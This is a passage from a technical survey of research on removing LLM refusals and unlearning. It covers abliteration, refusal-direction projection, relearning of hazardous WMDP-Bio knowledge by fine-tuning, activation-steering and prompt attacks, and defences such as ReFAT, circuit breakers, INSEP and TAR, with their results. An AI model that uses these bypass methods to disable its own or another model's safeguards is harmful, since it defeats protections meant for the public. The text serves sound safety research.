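A reply counted as recovered if it didn't open with a refusal or a safety warning. It could still be incoherent or off the subject, so the team also checked how closely each reply resembled the one that the model gave without the clamp:

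| Test set | Valid cases | No refusal | Resembled the original | Resembled it by a stricter standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 24 | 23 | 15 | 12 |
| HarmBench | 43 | 43 | 19 | 14 |

On HarmBench, the original answer came back in fewer than half of the cases. On AdvBench, an automatic check of how the replies began classed 19 as possible answers, four as partial refusals and one as a full refusal or broken text. Human labels were still pending, and none of the measures tests whether a recovered answer was correct or usable.

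Nearly all of the drift was in the direction that weakens the clamp. On AdvBench, the drift from lowering the refusal features was 0.127, compared with 0.131 in total. This lowering can't explain the recovery by itself, because replaying only the changes in the clamped features restored none of the 24 replies, but it may have helped in combination with the rest of δ.

Clamping more features didn't prevent recovery either. The team varied the number of features clamped at one layer and found the valid cases again for each number. With 5 to 20 features clamped, between 93% and 100% of refusals disappeared. With 61, all 64 refusals disappeared, but only eight replies resembled the originals, so the clamp was apparently damaging the model's replies in general.

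A more serious problem is that the team tuned δ separately for each prompt, towards a known target. For WMDP-Bio, the target was the correct option, and for refusal it included the unclamped model's reply. Picking one option out of four takes only two bits, and δ has thousands of coordinates, so the same search might also push the model to a wrong option, or to the right option on a question it couldn't answer even without the clamp. Cui and colleagues don't report testing either possibility, so their 90 restored answers don't show that the clamped model still had the knowledge.

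Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, required each attack to work on any prompt, which reduces the risk that the attack itself supplies the answers. A single perturbation that raises accuracy on many unseen questions can't contain a separate answer to each one.

The refusal test also reveals little about safety fine-tuning. Its valid cases are prompts that the model answered without the clamp, so any safety training it had received hadn't stopped those answers, and the refusals that δ removed came from the clamp. Fine-tuning spreads its changes over the weights and has no list of features to hold fixed, so a similar test of fine-tuning would first have to define what it means for the fine-tuning to stay in force.

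### Recovery through the SAE reconstruction error

Cui and colleagues also divided δ into parts and added each part back separately, with the clamp still on. One part is the change that the SAE registers in its features, D(E(x_clamped + δ)) − D(E(x_clamped)). The rest is a change in the reconstruction error. The table shows how many of the 24 AdvBench refusals each part removed:

| Part of δ added back | Refusals removed |
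|---|---|
| All of it | 23 |
| Change in the reconstruction error | 23 |
| Changes in unclamped features | 2 |
| Changes in clamped features | 0 |

"SAE residual" is the paper's term for the reconstruction error and is unrelated to residual connections. A residual connection carries every part of δ forward, including any the SAE can't reconstruct. The result therefore doesn't show that residual connections favour recovery, although δ does reach later layers through them.

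It also doesn't show that the model normally keeps information about refusal in the SAE's error, the part the SAE misses. An SAE feature switches on only when its reading passes a threshold. If the threshold is 2 and the reading rises from 0.5 to 1.5, the feature stays at zero and the whole change goes into the error. Many small changes, including random ones, could end up there for the same reason. An optimiser can also find routes the model doesn't ordinarily use, as Tanyel and Ayvaz showed for trained directions.

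It is fairly safe to conclude that a developer who monitors only the SAE's features could miss a change that can remove a refusal.

### Relearning from a little data

In a relearning test, a researcher fine-tunes an unlearned model on a small amount of data and checks whether the removed knowledge returns. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an early case from a 2024 audit by Łucki and colleagues. Unlearning had lowered a model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on five examples, taken from material the model was supposed to keep, brought it back to 62.4%.

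Che and colleagues repeated this kind of test on a larger scale, with 65 versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct produced by eight unlearning methods. They used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. Accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose by more than 30 percentage points for every method that had preserved the model's general ability. A single step raised it by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

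Relearning is a form of retraining, so it doesn't count as a bypass. It measures how much training a model needs to recover a lost ability, but only if the training doesn't teach the ability afresh. Feng and colleagues showed that this can happen by fine-tuning Phi-1.5 on questions about some of the invented authors in the TOFU dataset. Accuracy also rose on held-out questions, which the team had expected to be independent of the training questions. TOFU came out after Phi-1.5, so the model can't have been remembering the answers and must have picked up patterns in the dataset.

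Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, controlled for this with a model that had never learned the facts. They fine-tuned the unlearned models and the control on the same subset of authors, tested them on other authors, and subtracted the control's gain. For example, if 40% of the suppressed answers returned in an unlearned model and 15% appeared in the control, the difference would be 25 percentage points.

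How much suppressed behaviour returns depends heavily on how the developer carried out the unlearning. In the same study, one method produced models that a separate causal measure showed were altered to different depths. The deeply altered models regained 2.5% of their suppressed answers, while the shallower ones regained 80%. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) also reports limited relearning. After 1,000 steps of training on two unlearned topics, its model answered only 9 of 60 questions on three other unlearned topics.

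A low recovery figure can also mean that unlearning has damaged the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) compared 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that some regained little because their general behaviour had already collapsed. A version made with RMU, a method that disturbs the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, regained 27 percentage points.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions of a model's representations, which relearning easily restores, and leaves the minor ones largely unchanged. If safety training also mostly changes the dominant directions, a little fine-tuning might undo it for the same reason, but the experiments tested the unlearning of knowledge rather than refusal training.

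### Reading suppressed knowledge from intermediate layers

The third kind of test looks for the knowledge before the model suppresses it. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer to show which tokens the stream already favours. *TULIP* (2026) explains why this can work. It took an intermediate vector from a model that knew a set of facts and inserted it into a model that had never learned them, and the second model produced the right token for every fact. The vector already determined the answer, and the later layers only converted it into a token.

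An edit in the last few layers can come too late to remove the targeted knowledge. In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), the logit lens recovered almost none of the targeted facts after edits at layers 9 and 16, but after edits at layer 30 it recovered about as many as before editing.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves that even the final vector can hold information that the output doesn't reveal. Suppose moving the vector along some direction adds the same amount to every token's score, so that scores of 3 and 1 become, say, 8 and 6. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so they stay the same, and the output doesn't reveal whatever the vector encodes along that direction.

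To look for unlearned information that remained in the models, the team trained a new output matrix at each layer. They used 80% of the questions about the unlearned material for training and tested on the rest. The correct answer to one question was 2005. A version of Llama 2 7B that had unlearned the material answered 2004, while the matrix trained at layer 28 produced 2005. The new matrices also recovered knowledge from RMU models, which had scored well in earlier tests with linear probes.

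The same training makes the result harder to interpret. An output matrix for Llama 2 7B has about 130 million entries, and the team trained it on the material the model was meant to forget. Some of the recovered answers could come from patterns the matrix learned, as in the relearning tests.

Song and colleagues avoid this problem with a method that needs no training on the forgotten facts. Their Jacobian lens estimates how a change at one layer would affect a later layer, averaged over ordinary text, and uses this estimate to translate the earlier vector:

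token scores = W · N(Jx)

Here J is the averaged Jacobian, N is the final normalisation and W is the final matrix. A fact counted as accessible if the model didn't state it but a related token reached the top ten at some middle or late layer. The score rescales each model's rate of accessible facts so that a model that had never learned the facts gets 0 and the original model gets 1. If those two models had rates of 10% and 60%, a model that had unlearned the facts and had a rate of 45% would score 35/50, or 0.7.

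The median score across 398 publicly released models was 0.69. By this measure, the typical model had moved less than a third of the way towards never having learned the facts. Models with higher scores also tended to relearn faster (rank correlation of −0.70 with the number of steps needed) and, more weakly, to relearn more (0.35). Among models that had passed the usual test of forgetting, the correlation between score and amount relearned was only 0.18.

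The score predicted which individual facts would return little or no better than guessing, with results between 0.50 and 0.56 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. It also became unreliable once the team trained models to lower it. The score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of suppressed answers that returned after relearning rose from 28% to 39%.

A behavioural tendency is harder to detect inside a model than a fact. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained a probe to distinguish two versions of the same prompts. It was 99% accurate before unlearning and 93% to 99% accurate afterwards. This shows that the model still distinguished the two versions, but not that it was still inclined to deceive. A probe for predicting which prompts would lead the original model to deceive was barely better than chance, so the experiment couldn't settle whether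 that inclination had survived. A test of suppressed refusal would face the same problem, because a model can recognise a harmful request without being about to refuse it.

### Access to activations, weights and prompts

The recovery method used by Cui and colleagues requires access to the model's activations and gradients. Anyone with that much control could usually switch the clamp off, so the method has little practical value as an attack, and the team presents it as a diagnostic. It shows that a route to the suppressed behaviour exists inside the model, but not whether someone who can only type prompts could reach it.

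*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered model's internal state almost never exactly matches one that a prompt could produce. The possible prompts are discrete, and so are the states they produce. A typical steering vector moves the model away from all of these states, much as adding a random fraction to a whole number almost never gives another whole number.

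The proof covers vectors computed as a difference of means, but not the tuned changes that Cui and colleagues used, although an exact match seems just as unlikely for those. It also covers only exact matches. A prompt could still produce a state close enough to have the same effect, a possibility that Mishra and colleagues leave to future work.

Prompts can also produce the same behaviour through quite different states. In one of the team's experiments, longer prompts that did get Llama 3.2 1B to comply moved its activations further from the steered ones. A simple text-based attack worked on between 77% and 99.7% of harmful requests in six chat models, and steering on at least 98%. In a seventh, which its developers had trained to resist internal perturbations, the text-based attack never worked and steering worked 91% of the time. The gap between the two kinds of access can therefore be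 negligible in one model and almost total in another. (These rates count only the absence of stock refusal phrases.)

Che and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using five attacks through prompts and six through changes to activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%, for the original model and for the best version from four of the eight unlearning methods:

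| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best attack on activations or weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

With representation rerouting, the best prompt attack gained two points and the best internal attack gained 40. Changing the model easily restored the knowledge, but none of the five prompt attacks came close to doing so. The last method resisted both kinds of attack better, but its models often had trouble producing fluent text.

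Fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, and at least as well as private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning can therefore give a cautious estimate of what a future prompt attack might achieve. The refusal tests covered only nine models. Fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompt attacks, but there was no clear evidence that models more vulnerable to one were more vulnerable to the other. All of the models were versions of Llama 3 8B, whereas *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) covers 21 openly available models.

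Even a successful prompt doesn't always show that the knowledge was still in the model, because the prompt itself can supply answers. Feng and colleagues calculated that an optimised string of 100 tokens can hold at most about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 needed to encode the answers that one such attack got right on WMDP-Bio. To show that a string can carry answers, they optimised one on a copy of Llama 3.2 1B that had memorised the test, and it raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. But if an attacker optimised the string on only a few questions, the other correct answers must have come from the model's own knowledge.

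The closest thing to a prompt-based test of the SAE clamp is Cui and colleagues' comparison with soft suffixes, which are freely adjustable vectors placed after the prompt. The suffixes also removed refusals, but they moved the clamped features much further than the projected changes did. Users have even less freedom because they can enter only real tokens.

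## Methods for making safety training harder to bypass

Most attempts to protect safety training spread the refusal signal over more directions or make it harder for an attacker to find, but attackers may still be able to bypass the training. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 5, and four perpendicular directions contribute 2 each. Deleting one direction leaves a score of 6, so the model still refuses, but deleting two leaves 4 and the model answers. To test whether a defence prevents such bypasses, researchers have to design attacks specifically for it.

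The attack in most of these evaluations is abliteration, the common name for projecting a refusal direction out of a model's weights.

### Longer refusals

Standard refusals are short and much alike, which may be why a single direction captures so much of them. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, fine-tuned three chat models on longer ones. Each consisted of a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical explanation. GPT-4o wrote these replies for 4,289 harmful prompts, and the team mixed in 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The table shows refusal rates on 550 other harmful questions:

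| Model | Original | Original, abliterated | Longer refusals | Longer refusals, abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 96.7% |

The retraining lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Abliteration then did more damage than it had to the original models. It cut the retrained Llama 2's MMLU score from 46.4 to 41.8, and the original's from 47.5 to 46.8. The team takes this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with the model's other abilities.

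The attack was partly tailored to the defence, since the team recomputed the candidate directions from each retrained model and kept the one that reduced refusal most while leaving at least 70% of replies coherent. But they removed only one direction at a time. Removing any single direction was not enough, as one would expect if the signal had spread, but removing several together might have been.

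The comparison used the original models as baselines, not models retrained on short refusals to the same prompts, so some of the benefit may come from the extra safety training. The judge also labelled replies as safe or unsafe, so an abliterated model that gave only the neutral overview could count as having refused.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

Another group of defences removes the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse without it. Residual connections and normalisation operate as usual, so the model can learn to compensate by strengthening any route that still carries refusal to the output.

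Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, introduced this approach as ReFAT. They had found that four kinds of jailbreak prompt push the residual stream away from refusal, roughly along the refusal direction. Resetting that component to its usual value for harmful prompts disabled the attacks. Removing the direction during training could therefore stand in for a costly search for jailbreaks. For each batch, ReFAT recomputes r from randomly chosen prompts and replaces a harmful prompt's vector x by

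x − (r·x)r + c·r

where c is the average of r·x over harmless prompts. With r = (1, 0), x = (5, 2) and c = 1, the result is (1, 2), so the model has to refuse a prompt whose component along r looks harmless.

ReFAT made several attacks less successful on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and preserved abilities such as question answering. According to Young's summary of the result for Llama 3 8B, the success rate of ablation fell from 53% to 10%.

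DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, computes r once and switches ablation on at random:

x − q·m·(r·x)r

Here q is 0 or 1 for each layer, and m is 0 or 1 for each token at that layer. Some training examples also begin with part of a harmful reply, and the model has to return to refusing. Across four model families and six attacks, the attack success rate fell by about 95%, with little loss of ability.

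The attack removes r at every layer, while random ablation can skip some. If q were 1 half the time, only about one training pass in four billion would ablate all 32 layers of a model. The model could therefore learn to write r again after ablation removes it at one layer, which would fail against the attack. DeepRefusal did resist attacks on the refusal direction, so the models probably learned more than this. But the training uses one fixed r, and the retrained model may have a new refusal direction for an attacker to find. Xie and colleagues tried updating r during training but found this too unstable.

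Adversarial safety training may not spread refusal across more dimensions. Young cites a study of one 7-billion-parameter model in which this training moved refusal to an earlier layer but left it in only a few dimensions.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) simulate the attack more directly in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), abliterates a copy of the model at each training step, then updates the original weights to make harmful replies less likely in the copy. In Gemma 3 1B, abliteration, the attack ART trains against, still succeeded 49% of the time, down from 93%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success of abliteration fell from 99% to 65%, and a fine-tuning attack worked as well as before, at about 77%.

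### Rerouting harmful representations

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the internal states that produce harmful answers. Training pushes the model's activations on harmful text away from their original values and keeps those on harmless text close to theirs. If this works, an attacker who removes refusal still doesn't get a usable answer, so the method would come closer to blocking the bypass than spreading refusal does.

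According to the survey by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, the original evaluation covered two models and eight kinds of attack, not including abliteration. Xie and colleagues later found that two kinds of attack easily broke existing defences, including the strongest: attacks on the refusal direction, and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply. They also complain that circuit breakers tend to produce gibberish where a user needs a clear refusal.

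Brugere and colleagues describe another attack, which broke circuit breakers by deleting several directions after deleting one had failed. This fits the earlier tests by Che and colleagues, in which changes to activations or weights recovered most of the knowledge that rerouting had suppressed.

### Hiding the refusal direction

A difference of means can find a refusal direction only if harmful and harmless prompts have different averages. INSEP, the defence that Brugere and colleagues propose, trains a model to make the two groups overlap. At each layer, it measures their separation along r by

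d = (mean of r·x for harmful prompts − mean of r·x for harmless prompts)²/(sum of the two variances)

If the means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, d is 8. Moving the means to 3.5 and 2.5 lowers d to 0.5. Each training step selects the prompts that are still easiest to separate, recomputes r and reduces d. Other parts of the objective preserve the model's refusals and its helpful answers.

The model then has to recognise harmful requests by something that a difference of means does not capture. The earlier example of four clusters shows that this is possible, although there it was a way to get around concept erasure rather than to protect refusal.

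The team retrained six other defences and tested all seven on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. This gives the broadest comparison, although it comes from the developers of one of the methods. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5 7B, where harm runs from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Harm after removing one direction | Highest harm under five attacks | Coherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 | 99% |
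| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.85 | 99% |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.91 | 99% |
| ART | 0.16 | 0.60 | 98% |
| Refusal aliases | 0.04 | 0.12 | 54% |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.17 | 100% |

Refusal aliases replace the model's refusal activations with random substitutes and adjust later layers to read them. Nearly half of the replies under this method were incoherent, so its low harm scores are weak evidence of safety. INSEP kept the model's MMLU score unchanged and had the best average across the eight models on a measure that combined harm, reply quality and MMLU. Each of the other six defences did worse than no defence on at least one model.

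The low scores for older defences may understate how well they can work. Circuit breakers gave almost the same results as no defence under most of the attacks, which suggests that the published settings barely changed this model. After the team searched for better settings, the combined score for circuit breakers on Qwen2.5 7B rose from 0.46 to 0.76, against 0.86 for INSEP at its default settings. ReFAT's poor result, which differs greatly from its original one, may have a similar cause. INSEP also had an advantage because it was the only one of the seven that trained against prefilling, one of the five attacks.

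The other four attacks began by estimating refusal directions from example prompts, the step that INSEP obstructs. The prompts came largely from the same public collections as INSEP's training data. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a direction on ordinary models, but Brugere and colleagues did not test this attack on the defended model, so there is no recovery test designed against INSEP. INSEP also gave almost no protection from fine-tuning. After 100 steps, Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.72 for harm with INSEP and 0.73 without a defence.

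Like INSEP, decoy directions make it harder for an attacker to estimate the refusal direction. They add a strong false signal for the attacker to delete. Young reports that the decoys cut the success rate of one weight-editing attack on Llama 3 8B from 88.7% to 18%. An attacker who doesn't need to estimate a refusal direction could avoid both defences.

### Strengthening one direction

The group that developed the longer refusals also tried a simpler approach. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, strengthened the signal along one refusal direction without any training. Their method, Rank-One Safety Injection, changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

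W′ = W + αs w̄ᵀ

Here s is the refusal direction with length 1, α sets the strength, and w̄ is the average of W's rows. If the old matrix outputs y, the new one outputs y plus s multiplied by α and by the average of y's coordinates. For y = (1, 2, 3) and α = 0.1, this adds 0.2 times s. For y = (−1, −2, −3) and the same α, it adds −0.2 times s, which pushes away from refusal, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee more refusals.

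Refusal of harmful requests rose in all nine safety-trained models, most of all in Yi 6B, from 81.3% to 99.5%. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts, fell from 90.7% to 36.7% for Qwen2.5 7B. Scores on general benchmarks changed little. The largest loss was in Qwen2.5 0.5B, which answered 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%.

More strength therefore helps against prompts, although between 37% and 62% of the WildJailbreak prompts still worked on the four Qwen2.5 models. Against abliteration it should not help at all. Projecting s out of the new matrix gives

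(I − ssᵀ)W′ = (I − ssᵀ)W + α(s − s)w̄ᵀ = (I − ssᵀ)W

Deleting s removes the added term whatever the value of α, leaving exactly the model that the attacker would have got from the original weights. A direction recomputed from the strengthened model might differ somewhat from s, but an attacker who has the original model can use s instead. Strengthening s is therefore not an adequate replacement for spreading safety training across more directions as a defence against this attack.

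### Safeguards against fine-tuning

Some safeguards for models with public weights aim to survive further training. Tampering attack resistance (TAR) simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. SEAM arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's general abilities. Kuo and colleagues tested both against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The figures below are success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful prompts:

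| Safeguard and test set | No attack | Prefilling | Best of 96 abliterations | One abliteration chosen beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAM, BeaverTails | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% |
| SEAM, AdvBench | 0% | 7% | 96% | 84% |
| SEAM, HarmBench | 1% | 10% | 93% | 8% |
| TAR, BeaverTails | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% |
| TAR, AdvBench | 4% | 13% | 62% | 30% |
| TAR, HarmBench | 29% | 27% | 33% | 40% |

The paper summarises its results as a rise in the share of requests that succeed, from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The 16% comes from a smaller Llama model with TAR. The starting figure doesn't hold for TAR on HarmBench, where 29% of requests succeeded without any attack. The paper also gives conflicting figures for abliterating TAR on HarmBench, 33% in one table and 77% in another.

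The figures are high partly because the team counted a request as answered if any of 96 edited versions of the model answered it. If each version had an independent 2% chance of giving a harmful reply, at least one would do so 86% of the time. The last column gives a fairer comparison with a single attempt on the unedited model. SEAM still failed badly on two of the three test sets, but TAR's rate on BeaverTails barely rose.

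TAR's resistance came with a large drop in general ability. The model's MMLU accuracy was 47.4% with TAR, 63.0% with SEAM and 68.0% with neither. The model may therefore seem safer with TAR partly because it is less capable. Kuo and colleagues conclude that a safeguard which keeps refusal from failing but leaves harmful knowledge in the model will remain open to simple attacks.

### Normalisation and residual connections as targets

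None of these defences directly targets the normalisation or residual terms in the refusal-escape formula. Chen and colleagues leave that to future work. A defence that targeted these terms would need only to make their total effect small, because the safety–utility theorem concerns exact removal.

Training with the refusal direction removed might reduce this effect indirectly, because the gradients pass through every normalisation and residual connection. The training could also increase the effect by making refusal depend on features other than harmful meaning. Measuring the refusal-escape direction before and after training, then repeating the jailbreaks, would show which happens.

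### Successive generations of models

If newer safety training were harder to undo, later models should keep more of their refusals after an attack. Young tested this in November 2026 on earlier and later releases from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Mistral families. Some of the attacks removed refusal directions. Another, arbitrary-rank ablation (ARA), estimates no direction and instead adjusts the weights until the model's internal outputs on harmful prompts resemble those on harmless ones. The table shows how much more often the newer model refused, in percentage points:

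| Older and newer model | Before any edit | After removing directions | After ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, Qwen3.8 27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
| Mistral Small 2409, Mistral Small 3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

Resistance hasn't risen uniformly. The newer Mistral model refused far more often than the older one before the attack, but no more often after it. Gemma's small gain in resistance to direction removal came entirely from one collection of malicious-code prompts. On the public test sets, the newer Gemma model retained 6.8 points less refusal than the older one.

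Most of the individual differences are uncertain, because Young ran each attack only once on each of the larger models. Only OLMo's gain of 36.9 points exceeded the expected variation between runs under both ways he modelled it. An automatic judge counted the refusals, and nobody checked its labels by hand. The attacks also had a limited budget. A publicly released edit of Qwen3.8 27B refused 1.4% of the prompts, while the lowest refusal rate achieved by an attack in the study was 14.0%.

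Olmo 3.1's refusals had become harder to remove through an estimated direction, but ARA, a different edit of the weights, still removed most of them. The model refused between 42% and 68% of the prompts after edits that removed directions, but only 11% after ARA.

Young mentions one possible reason, from a study of a smaller OLMo 2 model. In that study, more varied openings to refusals spread the refusal signal across more dimensions and made removing a single direction less effective, as the longer refusals were also meant to do. He did not measure the number of dimensions in Olmo 3.1. The leak through output normalisation is another possible reason, but correcting one of the attacks for the leak lowered refusal in Olmo 3.1 by only 7.5 points, so the leak explains little of the gain for that attack.
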